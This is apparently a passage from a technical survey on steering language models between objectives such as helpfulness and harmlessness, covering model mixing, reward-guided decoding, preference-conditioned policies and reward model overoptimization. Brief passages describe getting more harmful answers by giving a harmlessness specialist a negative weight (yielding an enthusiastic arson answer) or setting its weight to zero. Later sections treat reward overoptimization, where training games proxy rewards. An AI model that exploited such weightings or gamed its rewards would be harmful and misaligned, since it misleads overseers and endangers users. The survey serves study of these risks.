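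The specialists in MOD need the same vocabulary of tokens, but they don't need the same architecture or size. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter model for code with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality:

| Model, or weights on code, safety and quality | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model alone | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
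| Safety model alone | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Quality model alone | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

With most of the weight on code, the combination was better than the code model on all four measures. With equal weights, it was better at reasoning than any of the three models but worse at coding than all of them. The derivation doesn't cover this experiment because the models differed in size and so couldn't share a reference policy. A developer therefore has to test each combination.

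Weights in MOD can be negative, as long as they sum to one. Shi and colleagues gave a weight of 5 to a helpfulness specialist and −4 to a harmlessness specialist. This lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9 and produced an enthusiastic answer to a question about arson. A soup with the same weights only repeated one word. Anyone who can run a harmlessness specialist with another model can therefore use it to make responses more harmful.

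### Guiding a frozen model with reward models

MOD requires a fully trained specialist for every objective. *GenARM* and *PARM* leave the main model unchanged and train reward models that guide it as it writes. An ordinary reward model scores complete responses, which gives little guidance on the next token. *GenARM* (2024) therefore uses *autoregressive reward models*, which are language models whose log-probabilities serve as rewards:

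r(x, y) = log p(y₁|x) + log p(y₂|x, y₁) + …

Here yₜ is token t of the response, and p is the reward model's probability for it. Developers train the reward model on comparisons between responses from the main model. Any reward can be written in this form, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, by making p(y|x) proportional to exp(r(x, y)). These constants don't affect the best policy.

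Putting these rewards into the closed-form solution gives a rule for the next token. Its probability is proportional to

π_ref(s) · p₁(s)^(w₁/β) · … · pₙ(s)^(wₙ/β)

Suppose the main model gives "Sure" a 60% chance of being the first word of its response and "Sorry" a 40% chance. The helpfulness reward model gives "Sure" 70%, and the harmlessness reward model gives it 10%. With a beta of 1, equal weights lower the probability of "Sure" to 43%, while weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness raise it to 66%. Like MOD, the rule doesn't account for how each token affects the rest of the response.

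GenARM needs one reward model for each objective and runs all of them at every step. *PARM* (2025) replaces them with a single reward model that takes into account the user's weights for the objectives. According to *UniARM* (2026), GenARM combines the outputs of separately trained reward models, while PARM combines sets of parameters inside one model.

| Method | Training for n objectives | Networks to run for each token | To add an objective |
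|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | n specialists | 1 | train one specialist |
| Bone Soups | n mixed ingredients, plus short trials | 1 | retrain all ingredients |
| HoE | n specialists, plus routers | 1 | train one specialist and new routers |
| MOD | n specialists | n | train one specialist |
| GenARM | n reward models | n + 1 | train one reward model |
| PARM | 1 reward model | 2 | retrain the reward model |

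With ten objectives, MOD would run 10 networks for every token, GenARM 11 and PARM 2. Specialists trained as adapters can share one copy of the original network, which saves memory, but each still has to compute its own prediction. For GenARM and PARM, the amount of computation also depends on the size of the reward models, which can be much smaller than the model they guide if both use the same set of tokens.

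## Can one model be told which trade-off to make?

PARM gives the user's weights to a reward model that guides a frozen language model. A *conditioned policy*, π(y|x, w), is instead a language model that takes the weights w directly, along with the prompt x, and adjusts its behaviour to them. Developers train this single model once, and users can then ask for different trade-offs.

### The shared training loop

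Most conditioned policies learn by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a set of weights at random.
2. Give the weights to the model along with a prompt.
3. Sample one or more responses from the model under those weights.
4. Score the responses on every objective, combine the scores using the same weights, and update the model to raise the total.

Over many repetitions, this maximises the average, over the drawn weights, of

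E[w·r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x, w) ‖ π_ref)

This is the weighted-sum task from the first section, averaged over w. A flexible enough model can solve it separately for each w, so for every choice of weights the ideal conditioned policy behaves like π_w, the model trained for those weights alone.

A real model may instead learn to ignore the weights. Suppose the reference policy is split evenly between full answers and refusals, as in the earlier example, and the weight on helpfulness is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A model that ignored the weights could do no better than stay at the reference policy, which scores 0.5 on average. The ideal conditioned policy averages 0.69 at a beta of 0.1, so using the weights helps a lot. At a beta of 1 it averages only 0.54, so under a strong KL penalty, training does little to push the model to use the weights.

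The way developers draw the weights also matters. They usually use a Dirichlet distribution with one adjustable number, the concentration. When it is 1, every combination of weights is equally likely. Lower values produce more extreme weights, and higher values produce more balanced ones.

### Weights in the prompt

Developers can write the weights into the prompt without changing the network's architecture. Rewards-in-Context, which Yang, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this indirectly. Developers fine-tune a model on example responses, with each response's scores stated in its prompt, so the model learns what a response with given scores looks like. When a user chooses weights, a separate mapping converts them into target scores for the prompt. In later rounds, the model writes new responses, and developers fine-tune it on the ones that score well.

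He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, object that this method imitates selected responses instead of directly optimising the rewards, which limits how far it can push the front outwards. Gu and colleagues, who propose a rival method, found that this one produced confused and repetitive text, especially with a large weight on harmlessness. Directional preference alignment, a similar method also from 2024, treats the weights as a direction in reward space and fine-tunes the model on sampled responses that score well in that direction.

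MO-ODPO, introduced in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), follows the shared loop more closely. It puts a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before the prompt and samples two responses. Reward models score both responses without the weights as input. An ordinary DPO update then treats the response with the higher weighted sum of scores as the chosen one.

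Suppose one response scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.50. With the weights reversed, it loses by 0.40 to 0.80, so the same pair gets the opposite label. The label depends only on which weighted sum is larger, so a narrow win produces the same label as a large one. Because π_w depends on the size of the gap, MO-ODPO doesn't aim exactly at it.

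Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of PaLM 2, trading off helpfulness against harmlessness, and the quality of a Reddit summary against its faithfulness. Its fronts dominated those of rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-conditioned model trained with reinforcement learning. Soups of specialists trained with online DPO reached higher scores on single objectives but gave worse trade-offs between them. On the summaries, Rewards-in-Context produced a well-spread front early and then stopped improving. Gupta and colleagues suggest imitation may be the cause.

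MOC, by He and colleagues, also puts the weights in the prompt, but it changes the training signal by adding a penalty when the average reward vector is too far from the weight vector. A drawback is that at equal weights the target is (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty discourages average rewards of 0.9 on both objectives, and the reward term has to counteract it.

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on recorded comparisons instead of new responses. It minimises a weighted average of DPO losses, drawing the weights at random and giving them to the model through learned embeddings placed before the prompt. After training, users can also choose how much the model differs from the original. To get the solution for a KL penalty c times as strong, they move the original model's scores 1/c of the way towards the trained model's.

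### Weights in the parameters

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, use the weights to mix parameters. For a chosen part of the network, their method (CLP) keeps one set of parameters per objective and combines them as

θ_w = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ

In CLP, each objective has its own set of parameters, and the objectives share the rest of the network. CLP mixes these sets with the same formula as a rewarded soup, but it trains them together on responses from the mixed models, whereas a soup averages specialists trained separately. CLP can also mix in some of the reference policy's parameters, which lets a user set the strength of the KL penalty.

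A variant of the toy example shows what joint training adds. If C's scores rise from 0.4 to 0.75 on both objectives, C has the highest weighted sum for any weight on helpfulness between 0.25 and 0.75. Without a KL penalty, the specialists still give only A and B, so combining them can't reliably produce C. A conditioned policy samples responses at equal weights during training, so it can learn to produce C, which scores best there. When Wang and colleagues ran this example, CLP learned to produce C and soups did not.

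Wang and colleagues compared three versions of CLP with soups and with a model that receives the weights in its prompt. One version mixes all the parameters, another only those of the attention layers, and the third only the final layer. The main tests used news summaries and a T5 model with 220 million parameters. The rewards for quality and for overlap with a human summary favoured longer summaries, while the reward for factual consistency favoured shorter ones. The plotted scores include the KL penalty, which avoids the false dents described in the third section.

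Mixing all the parameters or only the attention layers gave fronts that largely dominated those of soups and were wider than the prompted model's. With three rewards, soups were better at the extremes, where they are just specialists, but mixing all the parameters was better at all intermediate weights. The attention-only version did nearly as well with 20% of the extra memory. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, its win rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than the prompted model's and 9.5 points higher than that of soups.

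Mixing only the final layer worked poorly. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, the resulting Pareto front collapsed to a small region. A single layer probably has too little capacity to represent all the trade-offs.

### Panacea's singular values

Zhong and colleagues reduce the part that depends on the weights much further. Panacea freezes each large matrix W₀ of the network and adds a small trainable update:

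W = W₀ + UΣVᵀ, with Σ = diag(σ₁, …, σ_k, s·w₁, …, s·w_n)

Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds k learned numbers followed by the user's weights, each multiplied by a learned factor s. (These diagonal entries play the role of singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions.) If uᵢ and vᵢ are the columns of U and V, the formula expands to

W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ + s·w₁u_{k+1}v_{k+1}ᵀ + … + s·w_n u_{k+n}v_{k+n}ᵀ

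The first k terms of the update are the same for every user. Each objective adds one more term, scaled in proportion to the objective's weight. Zhong and colleagues used eight shared terms. They needed the factor s, learned separately for each matrix, because the shared singular values were usually between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than typical objective weights. Replacing s with any of several fixed factors made the fronts much worse.

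These are the hypervolumes from their 2024 tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, which used 7-billion-parameter models and weighted sums. The DPO figures measure accuracy on comparisons, so they are on a different scale from the reinforcement learning figures.

| Starting model | Training | Rewarded soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Reinforcement learning | 517 | 915 |
| Llama 2 | Reinforcement learning | 519 | 840 |
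| Llama 1 | DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Llama 2 | DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |

The large advantage under reinforcement learning shrinks to between 1% and 6% under DPO. On Llama 1, Panacea's front was also better than that of eleven models trained separately with reinforcement learning, one for each choice of weights. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning one trade-off helps with the others. In theory, though, nothing can beat a separate model that has reached the maximum for its own weights, so the separately trained models probably also did not reach that maximum.

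### LambdaMix: a mixture of adapters

LambdaMix, which Karouzos and Aletras introduced in 2026, gives each objective a complete low-rank adapter. The matrices in the network become

W(w) = W₀ + (α/r) · (w₁B₁A₁ + … + wₙBₙAₙ)

where r is the rank of each adapter, 8 in their experiments, and α is a fixed scaling constant. The formula averages the products BA, so it avoids the cross terms that appear when a soup averages B and A separately. Every B starts at zero, which makes the model identical to the original at first, whatever the weights.

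Gupta and colleagues object that mixing parameters for every request takes a lot of computation when users choose different weights. Adapters avoid most of this work because a server can compute W₀h once for an input h, then add w₁B₁A₁h and the other small terms using each user's weights.

Training follows the shared loop, with eight responses per prompt. Karouzos and Aletras normalise each reward within the group before weighting it, as GDPO does. They cycle through four weight settings rather than drawing new weights for every update. The settings are all the weight on one objective, all on the other, equal weights, and one combination drawn at random at the start. All four begin at equal weights and move towards these values. After 50 of the 500 updates, the two extreme settings already put 99.8% of the weight on one objective. About half the updates therefore train one adapter almost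 alone, much as in a soup, while the rest train the adapters on responses they produced together.

The main test used questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras evaluated each conditioned model at eleven settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest average score. A reversal is a step at which an objective's weight rises but its score falls. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

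| Method | Hypervolume | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness | Reversals (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 | 1, 0 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.7760 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 3, 2 |
| HoE | 0.7602 | 0.823 | 0.740 | 5, 3 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.7426 | 0.510 | 0.726 | 3, 1 |
| MOC | 0.7102 | 0.190 | 0.152 | 6, 4 |
| Panacea | 0.6906 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 5, 5 |
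| Original model | 0.6850 | – | – | – |

Each objective has ten steps, so a model whose scores varied only by chance would have about five reversals on each. Panacea and MOC did no better than chance in this test. Over all four models, LambdaMix had 5 reversals in 80 steps, compared with 30 for the model with weights in its prompt.

Panacea's weak results are little evidence about its design, because it had barely learned anything. Its hypervolume was almost the same as the original model's. The shared training settings may have limited its learning. Its factor s started at zero and could hardly have grown beyond 0.0005 in 500 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001.

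HoE did better than LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B, with a hypervolume of 0.7844 against 0.7625 and wider ranges in both helpfulness (6.1 against 3.7) and harmlessness (6.6 against 4.9). HoE trained on 96,000 responses in three stages, while LambdaMix used 32,000 in a single run. The extra training may have mattered more for Olmo because it started from a much lower hypervolume, 0.367.

### What the ablations show

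Karouzos and Aletras also trained versions of LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B with the adapter mixture, the objective weights or both fixed at 0.5 and 0.5. They evaluated all of them at the same eleven mixtures.

| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and objective weights (LambdaMix) | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
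| Objective weights only | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

The model learns to respond to a requested trade-off only if the adapter mixture and the objective weights vary together during training. If training uses equal objective weights for every mixture, the same behaviour is best for all of them, so nothing pushes the adapters to differ. If the objective weights vary but the mixture doesn't, the model receives no signal about which weights apply.

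The last row also shows that conditioning explains only part of LambdaMix's lead. The version that varied neither had a hypervolume of 0.8203, compared with 0.7760 for the model with weights in its prompt, so almost half of the gap between LambdaMix and that model exists without any conditioning. Some of this may be because LambdaMix has two adapters and the prompted model has one. Different starting values may also contribute, since Karouzos and Aletras describe architecture and starting values as fixed only for the ablations.

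A second task combined grade-school maths problems with instructions about format, length or word use. LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume than every baseline on the three Qwen models, but HoE again had the highest on Olmo, by 0.558 to 0.529. On Qwen3.6-27B, moving the weight from instructions to accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 47% to 95% and lowered the share of instructions followed from 98% to 75%. Neither share reversed direction as the weight moved, and none of the eleven settings dominated another.

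The third task was to rewrite online comments so that they reveal less about their authors while keeping most of the wording. On Qwen3.5-9B, the version of LambdaMix that normalises each reward had a hypervolume of 0.386, below Panacea (0.395) and HoE (0.429). The version without normalisation reached 0.438. The test had only 111 comments, so these differences are less reliable than those on the safety questions. Normalisation raised hypervolume on all four models for safety, two of four for maths and neither of the two for rewriting, so it is worth testing for each task.

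### Does the model follow the weights?

*Steerability* is how much a model's behaviour changes with the requested weights, and in the requested direction. A model can score highly without being steerable. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 on helpfulness and 8.487 on harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B. That setting alone has a hypervolume of 0.787, more than the combined hypervolume of all eleven settings of the model with weights in its prompt. A model that behaved this way whatever weights the user requested would therefore rank second in the table of methods.

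A wider range of settings doesn't necessarily give better trade-offs. On the maths task with Qwen3.6-27B, HoE's accuracy varied by 77 percentage points across its settings and LambdaMix's by 48, yet LambdaMix had the higher hypervolume. Most of HoE's extra range came from settings with lower accuracy, which few users would choose.

To measure whether the settings come out in the right order, He and colleagues use Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of settings in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. MOC scored a perfect 1.00 for both combinations of objectives, and Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 and 0.91. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, so 0.78 means that six were in the wrong order. Tau ignores the size of the changes, so a model whose scores barely moved would also get 1.00 if they moved in the right order. MOC's order was not perfect in later tests by Karouzos and Aletras,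 who adapted MOC to a different training algorithm.

Models that receive the weights in the prompt seem especially likely to ignore them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the smallest prompted model, with 60 million parameters, scored nearly the same for all weights, while one with 770 million responded to them much better. The prompted model with 220 million parameters needed about 60,000 training steps to become responsive, compared with 10,000 for the versions that mix all the parameters or the attention layers.

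The distribution of training weights can also cause a collapse, and the distribution that avoids this depends on the task. Gupta and colleagues found that a low Dirichlet concentration made MO-ODPO either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between, because most of the weights sampled in training were extreme. On summarization, a high concentration pushed all the responses towards a single compromise. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a lower concentration made summarization models more steerable, though it sometimes reduced quality slightly.

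Even a perfect conditioned policy won't necessarily change its behaviour evenly as the weight changes. In the example with full answers and refusals at a beta of 0.1, most of the change happens between weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A model that changed its behaviour in equal steps would be easier to use but further from the optimum of its own training task. Developers can make the optimal model easier to use by measuring its scores at many weights after training and, as in SURF, converting the position a user wants on the front into the weight that produces it. For a conditioned policy, this requires evaluation but no further training.

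Averages can also hide how a single answer changes. Karouzos and Aletras show LambdaMix's responses to a question about manipulative marketing. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the helpfulness score rose from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0. The harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8 even though its weight had dropped to zero. A user who changes the weights for one question may therefore not get the change seen on average.

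### An optimization gap and a geometric gap

*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* (2026) describes two recurring failures of conditioned models on helpfulness and harmlessness. In the *optimization gap*, conflicting gradients lead to fragmented behaviour across the preference weights. In the *geometric gap*, a weighted sum can't recover non-convex regions of the Pareto front. The paper evaluates a combination of meta-learning and a scalarization that accounts for the front's geometry. In its setting, addressing only one gap was insufficient.

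The optimization gap is plausible for any model that uses the same parameters for all preference weights, because an update that makes the model more helpful when the user asks for helpfulness can also change its answers when the user asks for harmlessness. Separate adapters should reduce this interference, since an adapter with a weight of zero receives no update.

The geometric gap is harder to reconcile with the convexity result from the third section, which rules out dents in the front of average rewards for a flexible enough model. Limited capacity can still cause dents, and the risk may be greater for a conditioned policy, which has to fit many behaviours into one network. Poor training can also produce what looks like a dent on a plot.

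A conditioned policy can easily fill even a real dent in the Pareto front of average scores. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing at random between several stored networks, but with a conditioned policy a developer can choose the weights at random instead. If a server sends the weights (1, 0) with 70% of requests and (0, 1) with the other 30%, the average scores lie on the straight line between the scores for those two settings, 70% of the way from (0, 1) to (1, 0). This works even with greedy decoding.

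The gap affects users who judge each response on its own and want response C from the original toy example. A different scalarization can help them. But it can also give better control when the front is convex, so an improvement wouldn't prove that the front was non-convex.

### What conditioning leaves open

Conditioning removes the need for a separate training run for each trade-off, but most of these methods still train on a weighted sum. The loop they share doesn't require the sum, and Panacea also has a Chebyshev version. The input can also be something other than a set of weights. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the same mechanisms to let a model vary its sensitivity to risk.

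Someone also has to choose the weights, and few users could say whether they want 0.6 or 0.7 on helpfulness. He et al. propose a small module that translates ordinary instructions into weights. Karouzos and Aletras mention two other approaches. Self-guided alignment infers preferences from the prompt, while UserAlign asks the user to compare responses and then picks one from a set of candidates. Inferring the weights adds another source of error, since a model can follow them perfectly and still give the user the wrong trade-off if the weights themselves are wrong.

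A developer may not want to offer every setting, because a user who can set the weight on harmlessness to zero can ask for a more harmful model. Karouzos and Aletras therefore recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where necessary. However, a minimum weight on harmlessness would not ensure a minimum level of harmlessness, since the weights, as Gupta and colleagues write, "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

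## How far can published Pareto fronts be trusted?

Most of the hypervolumes in the earlier sections are based on reward models, often the same ones that guided the training. A reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, an imperfect stand-in for a better judgement called the *gold reward*. Training can keep raising the proxy reward after the gold reward has started to fall. Because of this overoptimization, a plotted Pareto front can move outwards while the model's answers get worse.

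### Proxy and gold rewards

Measuring overoptimization directly would require human judgements at every stage of training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and trained language models against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any response without a human judge, they could track both the gold and proxy rewards throughout training.

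The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed this curve:

gold reward = d · (α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Scores start from zero at the reference policy. α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which was zero in most runs. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. The size of the language model mattered less. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for the model with 6 billion parameters as for the one with 1.2 billion.

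The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 4.5 for the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4. The table below uses these coefficients and sets the proxy reward equal to d, because Gao and colleagues found that the proxy eventually grew roughly linearly with d.

| d | KL distance | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
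| 12 | 144 | 12 | 0.07 |

Suppose that two methods, Near and Far, train for helpfulness and harmlessness with equal weights, and that both objectives follow this table. Near stops at d = 4.5 and Far at d = 8. Here are their scores, with hypervolumes measured from (0, 0):

| Method | Proxy scores | Proxy hypervolume | Gold scores | Gold hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | (4.5, 4.5) | 20 | (1.79, 1.79) | 3.2 |
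| Far | (8, 8) | 64 | (1.35, 1.35) | 1.8 |

On a plot of proxy rewards, Far dominates Near and has three times its hypervolume. By the gold rewards, Near dominates Far.

Overoptimization does not always reverse a ranking in this way. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy partly selects for high noise. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold reward. The gold reward then never falls, and every method's scores shrink by the same factor, so a front that dominates on proxy rewards also dominates on gold rewards. According to Gao and colleagues, the gold reward falls in practice mainly because training moves the language model towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training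 data, the reward model may still score longer answers higher when answers are already too long. The proxy can then misrank two methods that exploit this error to different degrees.

The fitted coefficients come from GPT-3 models and one set of training choices, so they can't predict where a current model's gold reward will peak. The rise and fall of gold reward is better established, since Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced it with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

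### Why a front can look better than it is

The most direct problem is using the same reward models for training and evaluation. Testing on new prompts helps only a little, because a reward model that overrates confident answers will probably overrate them on new prompts too. This reuse also explains why best-of-n scored so highly in MODPO's question-answering test.

A method can also push its front outwards just by moving further from the reference policy, because the highest average reward a policy can reach rises with the KL distance it is allowed. Using the same KL penalty strength, beta, for every method does not make these distances equal. In the toy example in the third section, the KL distances of models trained at the same beta differed by a factor of about 70.

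Models at the ends of a front tend to travel furthest. Suppose that both rewards are normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, with equal variance. If β is again the strength of the penalty, the best policy for weights w has

KL(π_w ‖ π_ref) = Var(w·r) / (2β²)

Equal weights average the two rewards, which cancels some of their variation. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the models at the two ends of the front have twice the KL distance of the model in the middle. If the correlation is −0.5, as it might be for conflicting objectives, they have four times the KL distance. Since d is the square root of that distance, the end models are at d = 9 when the middle model is at d = 4.5, and the invented curve gives them a gold reward of 1.09 instead of 1.79. The end models also put all of this optimization into a single proxy. A wide range of scores may look like good steerability,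 but it depends on the settings most exposed to overoptimization.

Comparing models at equal KL helps but does not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance without a measurable gain in gold reward. The penalty acted like early stopping in their tests, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A penalised model could therefore score higher on proxy rewards at equal KL without being any better.

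Methods also differ greatly in the KL distance they need for a similar gain in reward. For best-of-n, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 60,000 responses moves the policy only about 10 from the reference. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger distance. A policy can also change in ways that increase its KL distance without affecting either reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms. Equal KL is a reasonable standard for comparing two runs of the same algorithm, but less so for comparing a soup with a model trained by reinforcement learning.

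Reward models for different objectives can share a flaw, and a method that exploits it can shift the whole front. Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness models both add 0.2 points for every extra 100 words. A method that makes all its answers 300 words longer gains 0.6 on both axes, so its new front dominates its old one even if the answers are no better otherwise. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) also treats length as a likely component of learned rewards. It builds a transparent proxy from features such as length, repetition and relevance, and checks whether the gold reward rises with it. A separate reward model trained on similar data is a weak check on length bias.

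### The weaknesses of hypervolume

Hypervolume adds problems of its own. On the safety questions, Karouzos and Aletras convert each score s to (s + 9)/18 and measure from zero, which puts the reference point at a raw score of −9 on both axes. At equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, and the model with weights in its prompt scored 5.380 and 8.164. The hypervolumes of these two points depend heavily on where the measurement starts:

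| Reference point (raw scores) | LambdaMix | Weights in the prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−9, −9) | 255.1 | 246.8 | 1.03 |
| (5, 8) | 0.285 | 0.062 | 4.6 |

LambdaMix has the larger hypervolume either way because its point dominates the other. But its lead can be 3% or 360%, so a percentage gain in hypervolume is a poor measure of how much better the answers are.

Multiplying all the scores on one axis by ten multiplies every hypervolume by ten. This leaves the ranking within a paper unchanged, but comparisons between papers are meaningless without a common scale. Panacea's hypervolumes were in the hundreds for reinforcement learning and about 0.3 for DPO. If a paper scales scores by the best and worst results in its comparison and uses the worst result as the reference point, adding one very poor method moves that point and changes every method's hypervolume.

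Chance also inflates hypervolume, which depends on the best points and not on the ones they dominate. Suppose that the requested weights have no effect on a model, so its true helpfulness is the same at all eleven settings. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the eleven scores will be about 1.6 standard errors too high on average. Evaluating many stages of each training run and plotting only the best, as Zhou and colleagues did for MODPO, increases this bias because the best points are picked from more scores. A developer can avoid the bias by choosing the points with one set of prompts and scoring them with another.

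Small test sets make these errors larger. Karouzos and Aletras used 300 maths problems, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. They also report results from only one training run per method and setting, and a second run with a different random seed could land elsewhere on the plot. Testing on more prompts would reduce the measurement error, but estimating how much results vary between training runs requires repeating the training.

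### When several rewards have a common limit

With a single reward, a developer could stop training at the score where the gold reward peaks, but with several rewards, that score can depend on the scores of the other rewards. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied this by training GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, compared the wording of a reply with that of a human reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of a gold reward, they averaged several other automatic measures of the quality and diversity of the wording.

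They first trained on each reward alone and recorded the reward score at which the evaluation peaked, which they call the *proxy point*. They then fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation from both rewards together. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the two proxy points. A developer therefore can't find a safe limit for each reward model alone and assume that the limits still hold when the rewards are combined. Beyond the joint peak, a point that dominates another on the plot may represent a worse model.

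Moskovitz and colleagues use the joint proxy point as a target. Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to match its target. Each reward has its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which grows while the reward is below its target and shrinks while it is above. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the excessive score back down. An ordinary weighted sum never does this, because its weights can't be negative and so a higher score never lowers the total.

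Over five runs, this method finished with a higher evaluation score than ordinary training on a weighted sum. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, and so did the proxy points found separately. The method also held up better when training ran three times as long, because a fixed weighting suits only one length of training.

The method needs some access to the gold measure to find the targets, and it returns one policy, not a front. The evidence comes from one task with two rewards and a small model. The surface was fitted to runs that each trained on a single reward, so its peak is a prediction that none of those runs reached. But the comparison with separate targets supports the main point that the limit for one reward depends on the other.

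### Several reward models for one objective

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models for the same objective. If one of them wrongly gives a response a high score, the others may not. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are cautious rules, as this invented example shows:

| Response | Scores from three reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
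|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 9, 3, 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Solid | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean prefers the suspicious response because of a single high score, and both cautious rules prefer the solid one.

Their experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and usually five proxies. In some tests they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. With best-of-n, neither cautious rule led to any overoptimization. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Taking the mean still led to overoptimization with noisy labels.

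Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a KL penalty with a strength of 0.01. A single reward model needed a strength of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

The five reward models learned from the same comparisons and started from the same pretrained network. They differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. Such an ensemble can catch one model's accidental errors, but it is unlikely to catch a bias toward long responses that all five learned from the data. At five reward models per objective, ten objectives would need 50, with the cautious rule applied within each objective before the weights combine the scores. Taking the lowest score across objectives, as Chebyshev scalarization does, offers no protection if every reward model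 overrates the same response.

### Training the reward models again

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that the coefficients stay the same and that k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d. The final gold reward then rises by β · d · log k. With the invented coefficients, a single round of d = 8 gives a gold reward of 1.35, while four rounds of d = 2 give 4 × 1.45, or about 5.8. They caution that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) is a later study of the same procedure.

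The new comparisons have to cover the whole Pareto front, because a model trained mostly for harmlessness writes different answers from one trained mostly for helpfulness. Comparisons collected only at equal weights would not check the ends of the front, where overoptimization is probably worst.

Testing a reward model only on the trained model's own answers can mislead as well. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks in which success requires two things at once, such as a correct answer in the right format. They measure a scorer by its AUC, the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. A coin flip would get 0.5. On grade-school maths problems, these were the results for a scorer meant to judge format:

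| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures with the right format | 16% | 96% |
| AUC against all failures | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| AUC against failures with the wrong format | 0.997 | 0.995 |

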